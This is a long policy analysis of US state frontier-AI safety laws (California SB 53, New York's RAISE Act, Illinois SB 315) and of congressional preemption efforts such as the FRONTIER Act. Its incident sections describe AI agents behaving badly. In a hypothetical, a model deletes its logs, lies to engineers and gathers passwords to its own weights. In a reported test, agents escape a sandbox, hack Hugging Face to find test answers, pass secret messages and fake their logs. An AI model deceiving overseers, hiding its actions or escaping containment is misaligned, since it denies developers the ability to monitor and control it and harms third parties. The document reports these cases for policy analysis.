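| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, plus some fine-tuned models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, plus some distilled models | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of covered models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million training frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
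| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion | At least 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
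| Who receives them | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, broad | Yes, for risk staff | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
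| In effect | Never | 1 January 2026 | Replaced before it took effect | 1 January 2027 |

### One incident under both laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue uses an unreleased frontier model to write software at its offices in San Francisco and New York. On Monday 1 February 2027, when both laws are in force, an engineer notices that part of the model's activity log is missing. By noon on Wednesday, the safety team has established that the model deleted the entries and gave engineers false explanations when they asked about them. During the period missing from the log, the model had collected passwords for the computers that store its weights. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this behaviour.

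The company first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. The model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, so the incident qualifies if it materially increased catastrophic risk. The company's lawyers could argue that a few passwords did not make mass casualties or $1 billion of damage much more likely. Suppose they conclude instead that a model with access to its own weights did materially increase the risk.

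In New York, the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. On these facts, it must report to the new office by noon on Saturday 6 February. California gives it 15 days from discovering the incident, so it must report to the Office of Emergency Services by Thursday 18 February. The state could argue that the missing log entries on Monday counted as discovery, which would make the deadline two days earlier.

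Both states ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and a statement of whether it involved internal use. The company can therefore send the same report to both offices, ideally by Saturday.

If the model had also broken into a hospital's systems and put patients in imminent danger, both laws would require the company to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering the danger. Neither law specifies whether that warning replaces the ordinary report, so a careful company would submit both.

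The public might never learn which company was involved, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's emergency office will publish anonymised, combined information once a year from 2027, and New York's will do so from 2028. If the company missed both deadlines, each state could fine it up to $1 million for a first violation, an amount it earns in a little over four hours at $2 billion a year.

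New York's RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it would not apply to a model developed and run only in San Francisco that nobody used in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that SB 53 has no explicit limit of this kind.

### Illinois adds auditors

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes it as modelled on the California and New York laws. Like New York's law, it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, and the reports go to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including the audit, begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

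The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, would require each large frontier developer to undergo a yearly audit by an outside auditor with technical experience in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to unredacted documents, although the developer could require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

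The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, including its own framework, and whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is good enough, so a company that promised little and kept its promises would pass. The audit still fills a gap, because officials in California and New York otherwise depend on what a company publishes and reports, and on what its employees are willing to reveal. The working group made the same argument for outside checks in 2025.

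OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but endorsed Illinois's SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Both bills required yearly audits, so OpenAI can't have opposed SB 1047 over audits alone. The Illinois law does not ban risky releases, and by 2026 OpenAI was preparing to follow similar rules in two other states.

The audit rule creates a practical problem, because few people both understand frontier models well enough to audit a developer and have no financial ties to one. Two California bills from the 2025–2026 session address parts of this problem. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, originally proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to assess AI models. A developer that passed an assessment would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,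 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct.

SB 813's legal protection might have persuaded developers to accept assessment voluntarily, but a company that chooses among competing assessors has a reason to choose a lenient one, and the protection would have made a lenient certificate more valuable. A register can exclude auditors who are plainly unqualified or have conflicts of interest, but it can't make up for a lack of experts.

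### Other models in other states

The Illinois General Assembly also considered SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Unlike SB 315, which leaves people's existing rights to sue in place, SB 3444 would have removed some of them. Someone harmed by a developer that was careless but not reckless could have lost a case that ordinary negligence law would have allowed.

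Connecticut's SB 5 is not a frontier safety law like California's. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counted Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive law of that type, after California and New York.

Doug Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have made Utah the first state under full Republican control to pass such a law. It would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and protecting children, and it would have protected whistleblowers. The White House opposed the bill, and Fiefia has withdrawn it for now. Adding child safety gave legislators a more familiar reason to vote for a bill about frontier models. It also meant developers would have had to write a plan on a subject that California's framework rules leave out.

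### One template or a patchwork?

The three enacted laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and four kinds of incident, and they list the same ten subjects for a safety framework. Crowell & Moring concluded that the states had "effectively created a national compliance standard". Skadden put more weight on the differences, calling Illinois's audit requirement a significant step beyond the other two laws and advising developers to work out how to combine their compliance programmes.

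The differences between the state laws add work, but so far no developer has to break one state's law to obey another's. A company could publish one detailed framework, report every incident within 72 hours and hire one auditor a year. It would still have to report to different offices, file separate disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, and pay fees in both. That is a modest burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

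The three laws may not stay similar. New York's new office can add its own reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. If California raised its compute threshold to 10^27 and the other two states kept theirs at 10^26, their laws could cover a model that California's did not.

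All three texts let a developer meet some or all of its state duties by following an equivalent federal standard, but they differ on which standards qualify. Suppose a federal agency required incident reports within 72 hours but no audits. California's emergency office could accept that standard in place of its own reporting rule. New York could too, though developers would have to send its office copies of the reports. The Illinois bill, as passed by its first chamber, recognised a federal standard only if the standard also required independent audits, so developers there would have kept following the state's rules.

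## Have the state laws changed what AI developers do?

SB 53 gave California the power to fine large AI developers that break their own safety plans, but there is little public evidence that it has changed how they train or test models. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 2027, so the only evidence comes from SB 53's first eleven months. No fine under SB 53 had become public by early December. In July, OpenAI's models attacked another company, and state officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

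SB 53 requires companies to do a few new things, such as sending the state confidential summaries of the risks from models that only their own staff use. It also turns some existing practices, above all publishing a safety framework, into duties that a court can enforce. It leaves many decisions to the company, including how securely to isolate a model during a test.

### What developers published

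Most of the safety documents that SB 53 requires already existed in some form. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law, acknowledges in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* that the major developers had published frameworks voluntarily, but adds that not all developers reported enough, or in a consistent way. Senator Scott Wiener's office promoted SB 53 as a bill that "codifies these voluntary commitments".

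Anthropic supported California's AI safety bill in 2025 on the grounds that it would formalise what Anthropic and other companies already did, according to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). That December, Anthropic became the first major developer to set out how it would comply with the law, according to *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).

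Before SB 53, Anthropic relied on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document from 2023. Under that policy, the company tested models for dangerous capabilities and promised to strengthen safeguards as those capabilities grew, and to pause development if it could not do so. The compliance framework of December 2025 is a separate document that covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control of a model, and the company's response to incidents.

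The main difference between Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy is that California can fine the company for ignoring the framework. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praises the law for letting developers choose how to implement safety measures. That freedom also makes it easy to comply without changing much.

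### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as a "High" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its system for rating dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project claimed OpenAI had left out safeguards the framework required at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

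OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

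OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, though it wrote in the document published with the model that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that level. It did not take the same precaution for autonomy, where its evidence was also incomplete. This difference makes the complaint reasonable enough for the state to investigate, but it doesn't prove a breach, since a company can set different standards of proof for different dangers.

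The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The dispute also shows that such a plan can be hard to enforce, because the company that writes it can later argue about what it meant.

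Still, SB 53 increased the legal risk for developers. OpenAI was accused of breaking the law, and it replied that it was confident it complied. In 2025, the same accusation would have been about a broken promise, which carried no fine.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that usually prevent hacking. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software. The models found a flaw in that service, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the escape. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved about 700 agents,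 programs that use a model to act with little human direction, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

SB 53 requires a report of four kinds of incident. At least three of them don't fit the attack.

| Incident that SB 53 makes reportable | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury |
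| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No reported harm on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The deception category fits best. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 excludes some evaluations, but probably not OpenAI's, though KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. In the definition given by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the exclusion applies only to deception, and only to tests designed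 to provoke it. OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, and nothing in its account suggests that it asked the agents to hide their activity from its staff.

It is harder to show that the deception materially increased the risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and a court could reasonably decide either way. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets, which is far less serious. But a much worse attack is easier to imagine if hundreds of agents can hide their actions and attack a company before their developer notices.

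Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which doesn't settle whether this attack was.

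The state interprets SB 53 as not having required OpenAI to file a report, and the company is not publicly known to have filed one. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is unclear whether those authorities included the Office of Emergency Services.

A report on this attack might have added little, because OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The narrow rule probably mattered more for incidents that the public hadn't heard about. According to the state's complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI later acknowledged to California investigators more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*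 cautions that these cases were self-reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

At least one serious incident came before July. In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, and the public learned of it from Reuters months later. If SB 53 had covered loss of control that caused no injury, the state might have had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face, provided OpenAI had noticed the May incident.

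Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July attack. That is plausible, since the bill's reporting rule did not depend on anyone being hurt, but the state would still have had to connect the attack to a risk of critical harm.

SB 1047's yearly audits might have helped more, though the first might not have been finished by July. SB 53 requires no audit, so OpenAI could set the terms when it let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. The two groups looked at 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

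### Attempts to widen the reporting rule

OpenAI asked for a stronger law in August, after lobbying against SB 53 the year before. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It might miss a model's escape that stayed inside the developer's own network, even though such an escape could be the best early warning of a later attack.

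Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said that more regulation from California could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford the extra staff and software, though he also thought the rules might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His concern about smaller companies is weaker while SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers.

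Newsom's position also changed, though the changes to reporting are still proposals. In September he asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his expert panel recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline instead of the current 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

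### Enforcement through older laws

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and the company's wider testing practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without proper oversight. The cover of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

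The older laws probably suited Bonta better than SB 53. SB 53 provides for fines when a company breaks specific duties, and state officials had already said that the attack did not trigger the duty to report. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can challenge misleading or unfair conduct more generally and ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. That law also lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so Bonta could still rely on SB 53 in the case.

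Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, and held both entities responsible for all of them, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If violations are counted this way, a binding order to change its testing would matter far more to OpenAI than the financial penalty, though a court could count them differently.

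Officials in states without a frontier law also acted. In a letter of 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop testing models' ability to carry out complex attacks until it could do so safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They cited possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy law. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026). Private groups like these cannot seek fines under SB 53.

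In 2026 the most visible legal pressure on developers came from laws not written for AI. SB 53 may still help in cases under those laws, because it requires companies to publish promises that a court can compare with what they did.

### What happens when a company weakens its promises

The evidence so far mostly fits the view that SB 53 put into law what the leading developers already did. They had safety frameworks before it, and the July attack exposed weaknesses in testing that the law had not corrected. But a legal duty to continue a practice has little visible effect while companies are willing to continue it anyway, and would matter more when they want to stop. Anthropic made a similar argument for SB 53 in 2025, warning that without such a law companies might put growth ahead of safety.

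In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, because it was no longer willing to pause without a significant lead over its competitors. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

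SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from revising its promises. California can enforce a promise only while it is in the framework that the company publishes under the law, and the company can revise that framework. The law can stop a company from withdrawing its framework or from ignoring a promise that is still in it. This protects a minimum of honesty and disclosure, but the company still decides how much to promise.

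To find out whether the law has done more than this, researchers would need to compare each developer's frameworks from before and after January 2026 and count the commitments added, weakened or removed. They would also need internal records showing whether staff delayed a release or changed a test because of SB 53. A stricter framework wouldn't by itself show that California's law caused the change, because the European Union also requires developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks.

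California's first yearly summary of incident reports, due in 2027, will provide only limited evidence of whether the law has changed what developers do. If it shows no reports, that could mean that there were no reportable incidents or that companies failed to report them. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

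New York's requirement for more detailed frameworks takes effect in January 2027 and may offer a better test. If the same companies' frameworks become more specific that month, the law will be the most likely reason.

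## Why has Congress not overridden the state laws?

Congress has not overridden the state laws because supporters of preemption have never found a bill that could pass both chambers. In 2025 they tried to block state AI laws without offering federal rules to replace them, and failed twice. In 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed strict federal rules in return for overriding state laws on the same subjects. Neither chamber had voted on their bill by early December, and its sponsors had not agreed on whether states could go further than the federal rules.

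### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted criminal laws and general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known it contained the moratorium.

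Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, without Democratic votes. But Senate rules exclude provisions with only an incidental effect on federal spending or revenue from such a bill, and a ban on state laws costs the federal government nothing. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband grants, so a state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the money.

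The Senate's adviser on procedure asked Cruz to make clear that the condition applied only to a new $500 million fund, not to the existing broadband programme of about $42 billion. An equal split of the new fund would have given each of the fifty states $10 million. California could easily have turned that down, so the final version might have had the least effect on the state whose laws mattered most to frontier developers. Critics still feared that a state taking the new money would put its grants from the existing programme at risk.

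Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would block her state's law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. The exemptions applied only if a law did not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI. A company could have used that condition to challenge the laws Blackburn wanted to protect, and she abandoned the deal the next day. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether.

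The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. But Cruz also voted to remove it, because after the deal collapsed he had nothing to gain from a losing vote. The result therefore shows that this moratorium had too little support to pass, but not that 99 senators opposed preemption.

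### The attempt to use the defence bill

Supporters tried again that autumn with the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets defence policy. Congress passes it almost every year, so members often attach proposals that might fail alone. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked for a way to include AI preemption, and Trump publicly urged Congress to adopt a single federal standard through the defence bill or a separate one.

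Unlike the budget bill, a defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans would have had to win over Democrats. They had no agreed federal safety standard to offer in exchange, and some Republicans opposed overriding the state laws. In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was the wrong place for a measure overriding state AI laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts this as the second failed attempt in Congress. Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws a few days later.

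### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

The White House returned to Congress on 20 March 2026 with a legislative framework, in which it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework had no legal force, so a member of Congress still had to write a bill.

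Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year.

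The sponsors and their critics disagreed about what this would do to the state frontier laws. Trahan's office wrote that the laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the new federal standards, but Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override those laws. Trahan's explanation is more reliable, since her office had also named two other California laws that would lose all or part of their force. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other covers labelling AI-generated content.

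Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the consumer group Public Citizen opposed it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI also opposed the draft, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts.

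On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). For example, a state might require any company that offers a mental-health chatbot to make sure it never encourages suicide. The state would call that a rule about use, but if the only reliable way to comply were to retrain the model, a developer could call it a rule about development and ask a court to strike it down.

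Obernolte and Trahan then spent seven weeks revising the draft. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split the draft up. They put the safety rules for developers in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. Most duties would fall on companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That would include start-ups with large investments and modest sales, a group that SB 53 mostly exempts.

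The bill copies much of the state laws but is stricter in several ways:

- A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. SB 53 leaves the details to each company.
- A developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. This would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.
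- The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed assessor to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Auditors in Illinois will check only compliance.
- The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days.

The maximum fine for most violations is $1 million, as in SB 53, but each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that ignored its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million. According to the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he also saw flaws.

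### How it would treat the three state laws

Section 9(b) of the July bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits or other verification, and reporting incidents. The bill does not define "new". California could argue that SB 53 is not new because it took effect before the bill. A developer could answer that any duty beyond those in the federal bill is new. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the developer's reading, since it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause is meant to displace. A court might give the summary little weight, because Congress would be voting only on the bill.

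If the sponsors are right about their clause, California would lose most of SB 53. It could no longer require safety frameworks, reports on a new model's catastrophic risks, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, or incident reports. It is less clear whether California would lose the duty to follow a published framework, since section 9 mentions disclosing safety policies but not following them. But that duty covers only the framework that SB 53 requires a company to publish, so without that requirement California would have little left to enforce. SB 53's whistleblower protections would remain in force because they fall outside the three areas.

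Under the federal bill, New York would lose the RAISE Act's rules on detailed frameworks and 72-hour incident reports, and its new office would lose the power to add reporting requirements. The state might keep the disclosure statement that names a developer's owners, which doesn't address catastrophic risk. A developer could object that section 9 also covers some requirements to register before developing a model. The dispute might not matter much, because the federal bill contains a very similar register and sets a penalty of $10,000 a day, compared with New York's $1,000.

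The federal bill would override Illinois's yearly audit requirement as well as its rules on frameworks and incidents. It would require its own yearly audit on nearly the same terms, including the ban on financial ties between auditor and developer and the 30-day deadline for publishing the results.

State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident reports and to sue under the federal act. But if the US attorney general sued the same company over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop until the federal one ended. A state that thought the federal government was too lenient could do little in the meantime.

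Four savings clauses would preserve other state powers. States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for the AI their own agencies buy or use. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could therefore continue under the state's older consumer protection and nuisance laws. Fiefia could still propose the child protection plans in his Utah bill, but not its plans for preventing catastrophes. A large state might also gain some influence over developers by refusing to buy AI from those that don't meet its safety standards.

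The July bill would displace fewer kinds of state law than the June draft. It appears to leave California's training-data law in place, because that law does not concern catastrophic risk. But the bill drops the three-year limit, so its bar on state laws would last until Congress repealed it.

The bill's drafting also leaves gaps. Section 9 has no delayed start date, but developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California would immediately lose the power to enforce safety frameworks, while the federal duty might not begin until 1 March 2028. The government would have until 28 August 2027 to set up its system for receiving incident reports.

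Section 9 also protects every developer of an AI model, including those whose models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If a company used 10^24 operations to train a small model to design viruses, the federal bill would not require it to disclose the model's catastrophic risks, and states could not require it either. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Newsom criticised SB 1047 for also leaving out small but dangerous models, but under the federal bill states could not correct the omission.

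Read literally, section 9 would leave states free to pass some laws stricter than SB 53. It would stop a state from requiring a developer to provide a safety plan, but not from banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers would certainly argue that the ban obstructs the federal scheme, because the bill gives the Commerce Secretary the power to suspend models, and a court might agree.

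### Why the bill stalled

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, pressed for the committee to amend and vote on it in September and to add rules on containing models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in mid-September Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November. He thought the House could then recombine the AI bills and vote on them in December, but called the process "frustratingly slow".

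The House Science Committee approved its share of the package in July, but none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. The contested preemption clause was in a different bill, so it can't explain that delay. AI legislation also had to compete for time with Congress's other work in an election year.

### The arguments over a single national rule

Companies' most common argument for preemption is cost. Matt Schruers of CCIA told the December panel that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states, according to Keith. CCIA estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about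 how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity.

Even if the estimate were right for AI laws as a whole, Congress could learn little from it about SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because they don't regulate the hospitals, banks and shops that decide whether to adopt AI. The case for uniformity is stronger if the states' rules later diverge, because three incompatible testing standards could delay a developer's release, a more serious problem than the nuisance of three similar audits.

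Supporters of a single rule also cite national security. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, warning against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". But only three states have comprehensive frontier laws, and it is hard to see how publishing a safety plan would cause an American developer to lose its lead.

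A better version of the argument is that federal officials could use classified intelligence to respond if a foreign government stole a model's weights, while a state emergency office could do little. This supports requiring reports to the federal government, but it doesn't justify stopping California from asking for a copy of them.

Some supporters of a national rule object that large states make decisions for small ones. People in Wyoming don't elect California's legislators, but they use models whose developers follow California's rules. This is a serious democratic objection, and it would apply to any large state that went beyond a federal minimum. For now it matters little in practice, because people in Wyoming lose nothing when a developer publishes a safety framework. It would matter much more if California banned a model and its developer decided not to release it anywhere.

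Defenders of state authority point out that Congress has not acted. If the 2025 moratorium had passed and California had complied, the state could not have enforced SB 53's reporting rules in 2026, and no federal rule would have replaced them. The July bill, by contrast, would create federal duties, so its supporters can fairly argue that opposition to preemption is now one of the things delaying a stronger law. Subramanyam made roughly this case when the sponsors introduced the bill, calling the situation a "four-alarm fire" and asking for something that could pass this Congress, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

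Fiefia objects that AI changes too quickly for states to wait. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told the December panel. The three-year limit he criticised comes from the June draft, and his objection applies with more force to the July bill, which has no limit. Supporters could reply that the Commerce Department would have to review its requirements for safety frameworks every year, which is faster than most legislatures work. But the requirements would depend on who runs the department, and if officials wrote weak ones, no state could make up for them.

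States can also try out rules before Congress adopts them, and the FRONTIER Act is good evidence that this works. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, its register resembles New York's, and its compliance audit resembles Illinois's. Developers can follow the strictest rule nationwide, which leaves nothing to compare it with, so these were not scientific experiments. The states mainly supplied tested wording and showed that governors would sign it. Alan Butler of EPIC drew a similar lesson at the panel. He wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts.

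### Trahan's move to a federal floor

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal law. The revision would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

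The change might affect existing state laws less than future ones. The table assumes that the federal duties stay as they were in July and that the sponsors read section 9(b) correctly.

| State rule | July bill | With a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
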